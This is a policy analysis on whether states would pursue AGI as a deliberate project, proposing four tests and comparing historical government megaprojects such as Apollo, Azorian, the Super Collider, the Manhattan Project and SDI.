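# Would governments pursue AGI as a project in its own right, or only through weapons and surveillance programmes?

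## What would count as a government pursuing AGI on purpose?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. So far private companies rather than states have led the attempt to build either one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats this as a break with precedent, since states took a large part in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Governments spend on AI for particular jobs, such as recognising targets or searching for faces, and some of that spending could in principle lead to general AI that no government had set out to build.

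The phrase "pursuing AGI" is too broad to be useful. It covers a state laboratory under orders to build AGI and, loosely, a ministry that renews its licence for a company's chatbot. Renewing such a licence doesn't show that a government is trying to build AGI itself.

### Why the definitions matter to a budget

The question is hard partly because specialists define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. One is based on whether a system can do most economically valuable work, another on whether it can automate AI research, and another on how much it changes the economy. (Language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it, so it is safer to use as a list of definitions than as an authority.) The differences between definitions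 are large. In one survey the paper cites, the median date AI researchers gave was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which a casual reader could take for the same event.

More capable systems may not settle what counts as AGI either. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, reports that most papers on AGI never define "general purpose". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how the same system can count as AGI or not, depending on how one measures it. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

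Without a settled definition of AGI, a ministry would find it hard to write a budget line for it, because a finance officer will want to know what the money buys, by when, and how an auditor could tell that it had been delivered. A contractor could claim to have met a loose definition on the first day with a product already on sale, but under a strict one the ministry might pay for decades and have nothing to show.

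A government could set a measurable target for AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe one proposal that scores models on ten domains of human cognition, on which GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57 percent. They also discuss thresholds based on inputs, such as the computing power used in training. Officials can observe inputs more easily, but inputs do not determine what the resulting system can do. I expect a cautious ministry would prefer input thresholds.

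A budget line for chips and electricity is easy to audit, but it doesn't show whether the chips are used to train a general model (a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) or to forecast the weather.

American lawmakers have already run into the problem of defining AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed, in the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), that the Department of Defense set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. He defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI. Requiring "most" tasks is looser than requiring "nearly all", and requiring only the "potential" to match humans loosens the definition even more. That December Congress enacted a related provision, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence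 Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It drops AGI from the committee's name and omits the definition, but still uses the term in the list of duties. The committee must produce "measurable goals" to guide budgets for "advanced or general purpose" AI, but Congress did not define "advanced" or "general purpose".

"Superintelligence" is defined even less consistently. In September 2026 Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is very nearly Rounds's definition of AGI, so on paper Sanders wanted to make it a crime to build what Rounds wanted the Pentagon to plan for adopting. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition, AI that "exceeds" humans "across most domains". The first wording would cover a system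 that only matched people, but the second might not.

On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, which appears in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing statutory meaning of AI, so it refers to the whole field and not to superintelligence in the sense above. For now, a federal budget line for "Super Intelligence" could fund any kind of AI, including a spam filter. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, noted that a proposed new definition was due by late November and that the White House need not publish it.

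### Three routes

A state could come to hold AGI in three ways.

In a deliberate project, the state sets out to build general AI and organises the work around that aim. The four tests below are meant to identify such projects.

AGI could also arrive as a by-product of narrow programmes, which each fund a specific use. An air force might want better target recognition, and a police ministry might want to search video by description. Each improvement would make the underlying system a little more general, until the state had AGI without any minister having approved a plan to get it.

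A state could also acquire AGI from companies that built it for their own reasons. The mildest way is to buy access, but a government could also direct a company's work without owning it, or nationalise the company. The boundary between acquiring AGI and pursuing it deliberately is blurry. A government that seizes a finished model has acquired it, but starts a project of its own if it then tells the engineers to train a more general successor.

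### Many unnamed uses are still uses

A programme's official purpose is a poor guide to whether a state is pursuing AGI in its own right or through weapons and surveillance. A project's nominal function is the use officially given to it, whether or not that use explains the spending. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI in research, is a mild example. Most public descriptions stress science, yet Scientific American found that seven of the 26 challenges the department released concern nuclear weapons and national security. The department published the list itself, so it was hardly hiding these aims, but someone who knew only the nominal function would misjudge what the programme is for.

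An end in itself is a goal that a government funds for its own sake and not for what it will do. A vague, sweeping case for AI doesn't meet this definition if it rests on benefits, even benefits the government can't yet list. Trump's order praises what the technology makes possible in "science, medicine, and nearly every other domain of human endeavour". An older AI strategy from the UK Ministry of Defence lists "Unlock New Capabilities" among four outcomes the ministry wants. Neither document names a particular machine for a particular job, but both justify AI by its expected benefits.

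A government could want AGI as an end in itself or for many uses it has not yet named. One way to separate the two is to imagine somebody proving that AGI would never be useful for anything, since only a government that wanted it as an end in itself would still have a reason to fund it. Most official arguments depend on AGI being useful. This matters for the tests because a project can be entirely deliberate without being an end in itself.

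### Four tests

A deliberate AGI project is a state programme that passes all four of these:

1. Goal: general capability is the stated goal.
2. Money: the state ties money and staff to that goal.
3. Direction: the state directs the building and does not only buy.
4. Survival: the work would continue if the state dropped any one military or surveillance use.

The goal test depends on what officials describe, not the terms they use. A ministry that orders "a system able to do any desk job in government" passes even if it never mentions AGI. Using the phrase "Super Intelligence" in a speech is not enough to pass. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump promised to "only encourage superintelligence", but Common Dreams reported that he was also announcing the new name for AI at the time. His promise is therefore weak evidence that he wants superintelligence built. Agencies can use these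 terms just as loosely. NASA once told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that AGI and its superintelligent counterpart "could now be viewed as generative AI".

A government passes the money test only if somebody's budget and job depend on developing general capability. A strategy paper or a large order of chips isn't enough. The British defence strategy states that AI in defence has "no single overall owner". That may be sensible for spreading a tool through a large organisation, but it would be an odd way to run an AGI project, because nobody would be responsible if it failed.

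Contractors can build AGI under state direction, provided that the government decides what they build and can change or stop the work. The duties in Section 1535, by contrast, are mostly to evaluate, adopt and govern advanced AI. A committee could carry out all of them without anyone in government training a model.

The survival test is the hardest to apply because the event it concerns has usually not happened. The best evidence is a real cancellation, in which a use disappears and the work either continues or stops. Where there has been no cancellation, one can look at how many independent customers a programme has and whose budget pays for it. A project with fifty possible applications passes easily because the test removes only one use at a time. It would survive losing all fifty at once only if it were an end in itself.

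The four tests are about purpose, so a state could pass them all and never get AGI. A state that fails all four could still develop AGI by accident.

### A drone that learns to do everything else

Suppose a defence ministry funds a model that steers a drone home when an enemy jams its satellite signal. The model turns camera images into steering commands, so the programme is narrow by any standard. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the JASONs, a group of scientists who advise the US government, as saying that autonomy in existing weapons was "not even a small step" towards AGI. The JASONs were writing about older systems and defined AGI differently from this report, as the ability to set independent goals, but their verdict still seems right for the navigation model.

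Next the ministry adds functions to the drone. Pilots want to give it spoken orders, so it gets a language model. Analysts want it to describe what its cameras show. Each function has a user, a specification and a delivery date.

Next, the engineers find that one general model does all of these jobs better than the separate parts did. They train it on text, video, maps and code. The drone budget still pays for everything, and the engineers still report on flights and targets.

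Finally the logistics staff, the lawyers and the intelligence service start to use the model, and the ministry moves it to a new office with its own budget. The ministry orders the office to make the model as capable as possible at any task a staff officer might face, and the office's director keeps the job only if the model improves on tasks that nobody listed in advance. A year later parliament cancels the drone, but the office continues.

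| Stage | Goal | Money | Direction | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | No | No | Yes, of a narrow system | No |
| Added functions | No | No | Yes, of a narrow system | No |
| One general model, drone budget | No | No | Yes | No |
| Separate office, open-ended goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate office, but it licenses a company's model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Even at the third stage, when the technology becomes general, this is still not a deliberate AGI project. If the ministry dropped the drone at that point, the funding would end too, and nobody has asked for general capability except as a means to better flying. If the model turned out to match people at nearly everything, the ministry would have reached AGI as a by-product.

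A government office developing an AI model for a drone programme would count as pursuing AGI on purpose once it had an open-ended goal and a budget that did not depend on the drone. The model itself would not have to change, so inspecting the technology alone would not settle whether the government was pursuing AGI on purpose.

The new office might have a list of sixty tasks instead of an open-ended goal. If it would close once it had finished the list, it is still running a narrow programme, even with so many tasks. The programme stops being narrow when success depends on tasks outside the list, though reasonable people could draw the line somewhat earlier. If the office simply licenses a company's model, as in the last row, the ministry wants general capability and pays for it but builds nothing, so it is on the acquisition route whatever its mission statement says.

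### What secrecy does to the tests

These tests can be applied only if outsiders can see a project's orders, its budget and any cancellation. A classified project could pass every test without outsiders knowing. Its goal might appear only in a secret directive, its funding might be listed under another heading, and its official purpose might be to build a drone.

Even the open American process can be partly secret. Section 1535 requires the Deputy Secretary of Defense to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and to publish the unclassified portion, but the report may include a classified annex. The public might therefore see the passages on evaluation and guardrails but not those on resources or rival states' pursuit of AGI.

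States would also have a reason to hide an AGI project. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists concealing AGI facilities among the ways a state could protect itself from a preventive attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add, in the same volume, that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking what a state is doing would require intrusive monitoring of its military and economic secrets. Satellite images might show a large data centre, but not what the people inside had been told to build.

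Published orders and budgets can show that a project passes the tests, but their absence can't show that no project exists. A small research group is easy to hide, but a programme that needs vast amounts of electricity, many thousands of chips and a good share of the world's leading researchers is much harder to hide, so the lack of any public record of one is at least some evidence against it. That evidence is weaker in a state with no free press and no legislature that can demand the accounts.

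Secrecy can also make a government's programme look more advanced or ambitious than it is. A government may hint at a breakthrough it does not have, or a rival may mistake an ordinary classified drone programme for a race to AGI. Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about such programmes, so a state could start a real AGI project in response to one that exists only in its intelligence estimates.

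## Have governments funded large projects whose stated use did not justify the cost?

Governments have sometimes funded large projects whose official uses did not justify the cost. In a May 1961 memorandum, NASA head James Webb and US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara recommended doing so, advising that feats in space bring a country prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value is "marginal or economically unjustified". The memorandum, reprinted in NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, supplied the rationale for Project Apollo.

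Most cases are harder to interpret. When a project's stated use seems too small to justify its cost, that use may be a cover for a secret purpose. Or the use may be real, but officials may have chosen it because it brought funding or votes. In other cases the use is real but small, and another motive must explain the spending. Only these last cases show a government knowingly paying more than the stated use was worth.

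### Cover stories

In the 1950s the US Air Force ran an umbrella programme for reconnaissance satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, lists a project named Discoverer among the programme's three main parts. Officials publicly described Discoverer as scientific research, according to The Black Vault's *Corona Satellite Discoverer Program*, a page of declassified files, but its satellites carried cameras for a secret programme that the CIA called Corona. Those cameras took some 800,000 pictures between 1960 and 1972. The government did not announce their release until 1995, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*.

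The CIA needed a bolder cover story in the 1970s, when it tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The wreck lay nearly 17,000 feet down, and nobody had yet salvaged a ship from deeper than 245 feet, according to *The Glomar Explorer* (2012), a review in a CIA journal. The engineers chose a giant claw hung from a purpose-built ship, which was far too big to hide. The CIA's *Project AZORIAN* says that the billionaire Howard Hughes posed as the owner, and the public took the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* for a deep-sea mining vessel. The agency feared that the Soviet Union would try to protect the wreck if it learned the truth, according to *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*.

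Seabed mining worked as a cover story because hardly anybody did it, so few outsiders could have said that the ship looked wrong for the job. A May 1974 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, quoted by Gizmodo, described the industry as "in its infancy" and "potentially quite profitable". Seymour Hersh exposed the operation in the New York Times in 1975, Aid recounts in *Project Azorian*. The naval historian Norman Polmar told the Star-Advertiser that the cover story was good enough to prompt real research into seabed mining.

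The ship and Discoverer each had a specific intelligence task as their real aim, which explains why they were funded. Their stated uses do not explain it, since the ship was absurd as a mining venture and Discoverer was a strange thing for an air force to buy as pure science. These projects are therefore poor evidence that governments spend without a use in mind.

The public record can be wrong about a project's purpose for decades. A list of American science projects compiled in 1970 would have included Discoverer, and the government did not acknowledge until 1995 that it was a cover for spy satellites. Some project that now looks wasteful may also turn out to have had a hidden purpose. A state that wanted to hide an AGI project could pass off its data centres as commercial ones, because companies already build enormous data centres.

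### Uses that came with money or votes

American politicians promoted the interstate highways partly as a defence project. In the 1950s Congress named them the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways, and supporters argued that the army would need the roads to move and that city-dwellers would need them to flee a nuclear attack. The argument was honest, but ordinary drivers and hauliers were always going to be the main users, and they paid for most of the system through fuel taxes. The defence argument mainly helped win votes, by giving members of Congress a reason to accept a much larger federal role in building roads.

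The stated use of the Human Genome Project led more directly to a budget. In the 1980s the Department of Energy was among the first federal agencies to push for sequencing the whole human genome. It had inherited a duty to study how radiation affects people, and its officials argued that a full sequence would help researchers find mutations in the children of people harmed by radiation, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. The department had the authority and the money to pursue that question, whereas general research into human biology would have belonged to the National Institutes of Health.

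The official uses of the roads and the genome were real, and neither project was a waste, because both turned out to have much larger uses than the ones officials stressed. An agency that wanted general AI could easily justify it by a narrower use too. An energy department would say it needed the AI to speed up fusion research, and a health ministry would say it needed it to find drugs. Each project would look like a narrow programme on paper, even if its staff cared mostly about generality.

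### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

Apollo's official uses were real but small compared with its cost. Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that it cost roughly 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, about the same share as the Manhattan Project. That share would be about $100 billion today.

When President Kennedy took office in January 1961, NASA asked him for extra money. He approved some for large rockets but little for Apollo, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. On 12 April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and by the end of May Kennedy had committed the country to landing a man on the Moon within the decade. The Soviet lead had become much more visible in those weeks, while the scientific and practical uses of a Moon landing had not changed, which is good evidence that the lead persuaded him.

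The process began on 20 April, when Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon, an unmanned landing or a manned one. He also asked if any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The rest of his questions were about cost, working hours, rocket fuels and effort, and none asked what the country would do with a man on the Moon.

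NASA replied two days later, ranking the options by which country would achieve them first. It saw no chance of beating the Soviets to a laboratory in orbit, and it thought they could already land instruments on the Moon if they chose. But it thought the United States had a chance of landing the first man there, perhaps by 1967, if the country spent $33.7 billion on space over ten years instead of $22.3 billion. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Johnson that a manned landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one, so neither side had a significant head start.

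NASA also reminded the White House that the United States already led in communications and weather satellites, which would plainly help people. It conceded that communications satellites were "not as dramatic as manned flight". If usefulness had been the deciding factor, the satellites should have taken priority over manned flight.

American officials expected prestige to have practical benefits. On 28 April, Johnson (1961) told Kennedy in *Evaluation of Space Program* that other nations would tend to side with the country they expected to lead the world, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. An advisory report from the start of that year, which NASA has published, had put prestige first among five motives for a space programme. Webb and McNamara then sorted space projects by purpose (science, commerce, defence and prestige) and found the United States behind only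 in the spectacular flights that brought prestige. They called lunar exploration part of the battle along "the fluid front of the cold war".

Kennedy's advisers expected Apollo to win allies, so it was not an end in itself in this report's terms. Its stated use was weak only by the ordinary standards of science, trade and defence, as the officials who recommended it said.

### What Kennedy said in private

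Kennedy gave his own view of why Apollo mattered in November 1962, at a meeting he secretly recorded. Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's manned flights, wanted more than $400 million extra to keep the landing on schedule, but Webb, his superior, opposed asking for it. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy asked Webb whether Apollo was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was only one of the top priorities. Kennedy disagreed and said Apollo mattered for "international political reasons".

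Webb kept emphasising the scientific work that a moon landing would depend on, and a broader American "preeminence in space". Kennedy replied that the government was spending seven million dollars on making fresh water from salt water and seven billion on finding out about space. He said nobody would set priorities that way "except for the defense implications" and because the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system". He told Webb that without the race the country should not spend so much, "because I'm not that interested in space".

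Historians differ over that last remark. NASA's commentators treat the meeting as the bluntest surviving statement of why Kennedy backed Apollo. Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* instead interprets the remark as mainly about space science. The transcript partly supports this narrower reading, since Kennedy had just been arguing with Webb about scientific programmes. On either reading, he would not have spent as much as Apollo cost for the sake of knowledge. He said he would rather spread that research over five or ten years, and he named cancer as something else the country needed to find out about.

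A president trying to bring an agency head into line may exaggerate. Saying that "the government" wanted prestige is also a simplification. The president did, but Webb, NASA's head, wanted to use the same money to build a broad capability in space, and Holmes wanted to keep his schedule. Webb warned that if he put the landing above everything else, he would lose the support of scientists and industrialists who cared about the wider programme.

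By 1963, two years into the project, Kennedy was worried that prestige would not be enough and, like the highway builders, was looking for a use that would attract support. On another recording released by the JFK Library (2011), he told Webb that they had to "wrap around in this country, a military use" for the spending, because otherwise "it does look like a stunt". According to The Space Review, he also asked for other ways to justify the money. Webb argued that the whole civilian programme could be directly or indirectly useful to the military. McNamara, the defence secretary, who would have had to back that claim, disagreed.

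The Soviet Union was less committed to a lunar landing than the Americans supposed. Webb and McNamara had told Johnson that the Soviets had announced one as a major objective, but NASA's later account says that in late 1962 they had not yet committed to it and did not think the Americans were serious. Gagarin's flight showed that the Soviets were competing in space, but for a time only the Americans were committed to landing on the Moon. Karl Mueller's worry that leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's AGI programme has at least this precedent.

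Kennedy twice proposed a joint Moon mission with the Soviet Union. He first raised it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing, and he proposed it again at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev showed little interest. Kennedy probably would not have made these offers if he had wanted to win for its own sake. NASA concludes that he saw space as an extension of competition, and possibly of cooperation, between the two powers.

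Chessen and Martell, who want a national AGI programme, prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model because it was public, civilian and broad. But they want their programme to pursue specific uses, such as health care and cyber defence, and not AGI as an "abstract achievement or competitive milestone". Kennedy asked Johnson to find almost exactly that kind of milestone. Their programme is more like the useful satellites that NASA offered in 1961, which did not get the extra billions. They may be right about what would do the most good, but Apollo is weak evidence that a government would spend as much on their programme.

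### Can knowledge alone carry a large budget?

At the 1962 meeting Kennedy mentioned a particle accelerator at Stanford that was costing $125 million. He said everybody told him it made America number one in the world, but he couldn't remember what it was called. He added, "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!"

Seven years later, in April 1969, the physicist Robert Wilson argued for an accelerator before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy without claiming any practical use for it. He was building the machine in Illinois, at the laboratory now called Fermilab. Senator John Pastore asked if it had anything to do with the security of the country, and Wilson said he didn't believe so, according to the American Physical Society. Fermilab's *Some Words of Wilson* reproduces the exchange in which Pastore then asked whether it would help in the race with the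 Russians. Wilson replied that it would only do so in the long run, as a developing technology. He said that the accelerator did nothing directly to defend the country "except to make it worth defending", and compared it to good painting and great poetry.

Congress paid for the machine, so the testimony is some evidence, though limited, that a government will buy knowledge as an end in itself. According to the quotation site WIST, Pastore already supported the laboratory, so Wilson did not have to persuade an opponent. Wilson also appealed to honour and patriotism, which brings his case closer to an argument from prestige. The laboratory had local backing too, since communities across the country had competed to host it. Craig Hosmer, another member of the committee, acknowledged such pressures in *Remarks by Representative Craig Hosmer*, where he told accelerator scientists that Congress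 had no public reputation for "pristine objectivity" about geography.

The machine in Illinois also cost far less than Apollo. A harder test came in 1993, when physicists needed billions.

### The collider and the space station

In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted on whether to keep funding two very expensive projects. The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator in Texas that would smash protons together in a 54-mile circular tunnel to study the origin of matter. Space Station Freedom was to be a laboratory in orbit. On 23 June the House kept the station by a single vote (Los Angeles Times, 1993), and the next day it voted by almost two to one to end the collider. In *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993), the American Institute of Physics warned both camps not to treat the decisions as final.

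| | Space station | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Projected cost | About $25 billion | About $11 billion |
| Spent or appropriated by 1993 | About $9 billion | About $2 billion |
| House, June | Keep, 216–215 | End, 280–150 |
| Senate, September | Keep, 59–40 | Keep, 57–42 |
| House, final vote of the year shown | Keep, 220–196 (28 June) | End, 282–143 (19 October) |

A day after 216 members voted to save the station, only 150 voted to save the collider, so at least 66 of the station's supporters did not back the collider.

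Critics of the collider talked mostly about money. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) gives its initial estimated price as a little over $4 billion and puts rising cost at the top of its first list of reasons for the cancellation. The historian Riordan (2016), in *A Bridge Too Far*, calls it the largest and costliest basic-science project that anyone had attempted. According to AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993), Jim Slattery, who proposed the June amendment, told the House that the whole debate came down to costs and benefits and that the question would have been less pressing if the deficit had been smaller. The federal deficit was then about $300 billion.

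Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because the station was more than twice as expensive. It was not well managed either. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), its opponents complained a year later that taxpayers had spent $11.4 billion with nothing under construction. The House still voted 278 to 155 to keep it.

How cost estimates changed may have mattered more than their size. Apollo's managers also expected overruns. At the 1962 meeting Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, told Kennedy that nearly every programme so far had cost two or three times its first estimate. But Webb had originally told Congress that the lunar programme would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion, so in 1962 he could report that it would cost less than $20 billion. The collider's supporters had started with a low estimate and had to keep explaining why it was wrong.

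Both projects had supporters who stood to gain from them. Local politicians in Texas had looked forward to 15,000 jobs from the collider, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, and the station supported thousands of jobs in California. Jobs in one state were not enough to save the collider, whereas NASA had spread the station's contracts much more widely, which probably helped it. But this alone can't explain the votes of members of Congress whose districts gained nothing from either project.

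The station also belonged to a programme that Americans already knew. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, rested his case on that programme rather than on experiments. Without the station, he said, the nation's long commitment to sending people into space would end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding for Space Station*. The collider's defenders could appeal to national pride too. When the project was cancelled, Senator Bennett Johnston complained that the country had lost its nerve, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*. But few voters could have pictured what they were losing, and Kennedy had complained of much the same problem with the machine at Stanford.

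### What Russia explains about the station, and what it doesn't

In 1969 Pastore could still ask whether an accelerator would help against the Russians. By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the collider's nearest competitor was CERN, a laboratory that belonged to America's European allies. The United States had no reason to fear losing to CERN as Johnson had feared losing in space. The space station, however, gained a new purpose, which was to let the United States work with Russia and keep Russian rocket engineers employed on something harmless.

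This diplomatic purpose is a common explanation for the station's survival, but it explains the comfortable vote of 1994 better than the one-vote margin of June 1993. The two governments had discussed cooperation by that June, but they did not announce that they would build a station together until September. The history page *International Space Station narrowly avoids cancellation* nevertheless describes Russia as already part of the plans when the House voted in June.

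Lobbying explains more of the change in the vote during June. The station's one-vote win was on a bill to authorise it, and the House voted on its funding five days later. AIP's reporters had heard that as many as a dozen Democrats might switch sides against the station (*House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF*, 1993). Instead the margin grew to 24. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the White House and its allies had "hit the phones". The station was in danger that week, but the one-vote margin overstates how close it came to being cancelled.

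AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) and Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296* show that the Senate supported the station and the collider almost equally, so Congress as a whole did not prefer the station. The collider was cancelled because the House refused to give way. On 19 October, the House voted 282 to 143 to send its negotiators back with instructions to end the project (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993), and the Senate then accepted the cancellation. Crews had dug 11 miles of tunnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*, and Congress set aside $640 million to begin closing the site.

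### How much can a few chosen cases show?

Governments do fund projects whose stated use does not justify the cost, as Apollo alone shows. In the cases here, somebody usually had another reason to continue the funding. Kennedy was competing with the Soviet Union. The space station had contractors and an established astronaut programme to support and, from late 1993, a role in relations with Russia. Fermilab fits this pattern least well, since Wilson denied any military use and claimed only a long-term advantage over the Russians, but he still had the support of a sympathetic senator and the host state.

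We can't estimate from these cases how often governments fund such projects. The cases are all famous and all American, partly because the United States publishes its old memos and counts its votes in public. Proposals that a finance ministry rejected early left little trace. To conclude that a rival makes governments more willing to pay, we would need to know how many projects had a rival and were not funded.

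Almost every large project employs some politician's voters and has a foreign competitor of some kind, so finding a constituency or a rival afterwards is weak evidence that it explains the funding. The collider had a constituency, and Congress still cancelled it. Comparing it with the station is useful because the same House voted on both in the same week, but the two projects differed in price, money already spent, location and public appeal, and two votes are too few to separate the effects of those differences.

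Apollo is the best evidence because Kennedy recorded his private meetings, and the recordings make it harder to believe that he was simply enthusiastic about space. NASA's historians observe that many people had assumed he was because the project was so large.

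## What makes a government approve a crash programme?

A crash programme is a project to which a state gives exceptional funding and priority so that it reaches one goal quickly. Apollo was one, and Kennedy committed to it within weeks of Gagarin's flight. The Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs, took more than three years to win full approval, so its records show in more detail what officials wanted to know before they funded it.

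### From $6,000 to $2 billion

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon realised that it might make a bomb possible. Those who asked the US Army and Navy for research money got nothing, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. In October 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard and the economist Alexander Sachs persuaded President Roosevelt to set up an advisory committee. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for experiments at Columbia University. The committee's first report had mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account from 1945. Yet in April 1940 the committee chose to continue only on a small scale, although Szilard and Sachs wanted to go faster.

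The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of British scientists, then gave much more definite estimates. It calculated that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee also described the trigger, a double gun that would fire two pieces of uranium together, and thought a modern bomber could carry the bomb. Its members admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a piece of uranium below a critical size doesn't explode.

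A draft of the MAUD Report reached Vannevar Bush, the head of Roosevelt's wartime research office, in July 1941, a few days after an American study had disappointed him. The Department of Energy's account, *The MAUD Report*, attributes the draft's influence to its production plan and to its authors, whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted. The draft also reminded the Americans that Germany had been working on uranium.

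Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. The president let him find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but kept the decision on production for himself. A month later, a review under the physicist Arthur Compton put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt returned the papers with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

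Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. Bush's report that month itemised costs of $500 million, and the government eventually spent more than $2 billion. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* argues that no single decision created the project, because each earlier commitment had made the next one more likely.

Officials underestimated the cost of the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an original estimate of $148 million and a final cost of $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. A much smaller overrun helped to get the Texas collider cancelled half a century later. But the bomb was secret, and in February 1944 congressional leaders in effect agreed to give the War Department as much money as it wanted without knowing what the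 money was for.

### What had changed by 1942

By the end of 1942 the Manhattan Project had a specified product, a credible way to build it, a feared rival and a sponsor with authority. The product was a bomb whose size and approximate power were known, and it would have been obvious whether it had worked.

The route to an atomic bomb was credible but not certain. The US government paid for several ways of making the explosive material at once because nobody knew which would work best. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing plutonium reactors one day before physicists in Chicago first got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

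The sponsor was Bush, who could see the president in person. From June 1941 he ran an office with the authority to develop new technologies as well as study them. The original uranium committee had depended on the Army and Navy for money.

The United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but this fear was largely mistaken. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about imagined arms races, reports that German leaders considered rushing to build a bomb and decided against it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argued that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project. So a government only has to believe it has a rival. The work also continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb that July. The MAUD Committee had expected that even after the war no nation would want to be caught without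 such a weapon.

The bomb project alone can't show which of these conditions mattered most. The British plan, Bush's new office and America's entry into the war all came within about seven months, and any of them might have persuaded Roosevelt.

### Star Wars had no settled design

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, had a rival and a powerful sponsor but no settled product. President Reagan announced it in March 1983 as a way to defend the United States against nuclear missiles without relying on the threat of retaliation. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 119* (1984) cited Soviet work on missile defence as one reason to begin.

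Officials did not claim to know how the defence would work. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) said the programme's purpose was to find out "whether, and if so, how" new technology could provide it. According to an official summary, *President's Strategic Defense Initiative*, the research was meant to let a later president and Congress decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything.

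The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had no overall design until 1987, and that design soon changed, mainly because of Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small interceptors in orbit. *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, warned that officials could not set detailed requirements without a stable design. GAO's *Strategic Defense System* reported estimates of $69.6 billion to $87 billion for completing the first phase alone. In 1991 the mission changed too, from defence against a massive Soviet attack to defence against a limited strike by anyone.

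Between 1985 and 1993 the government spent $30.4 billion on missile defence, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense*. It spread the money over many possible approaches. Of the $20.9 billion that the SDI organisation had received through fiscal 1991, GAO reported, $6.3 billion was for sensors, $4.9 billion for beam weapons and $4.8 billion for weapons that destroy a missile by hitting it.

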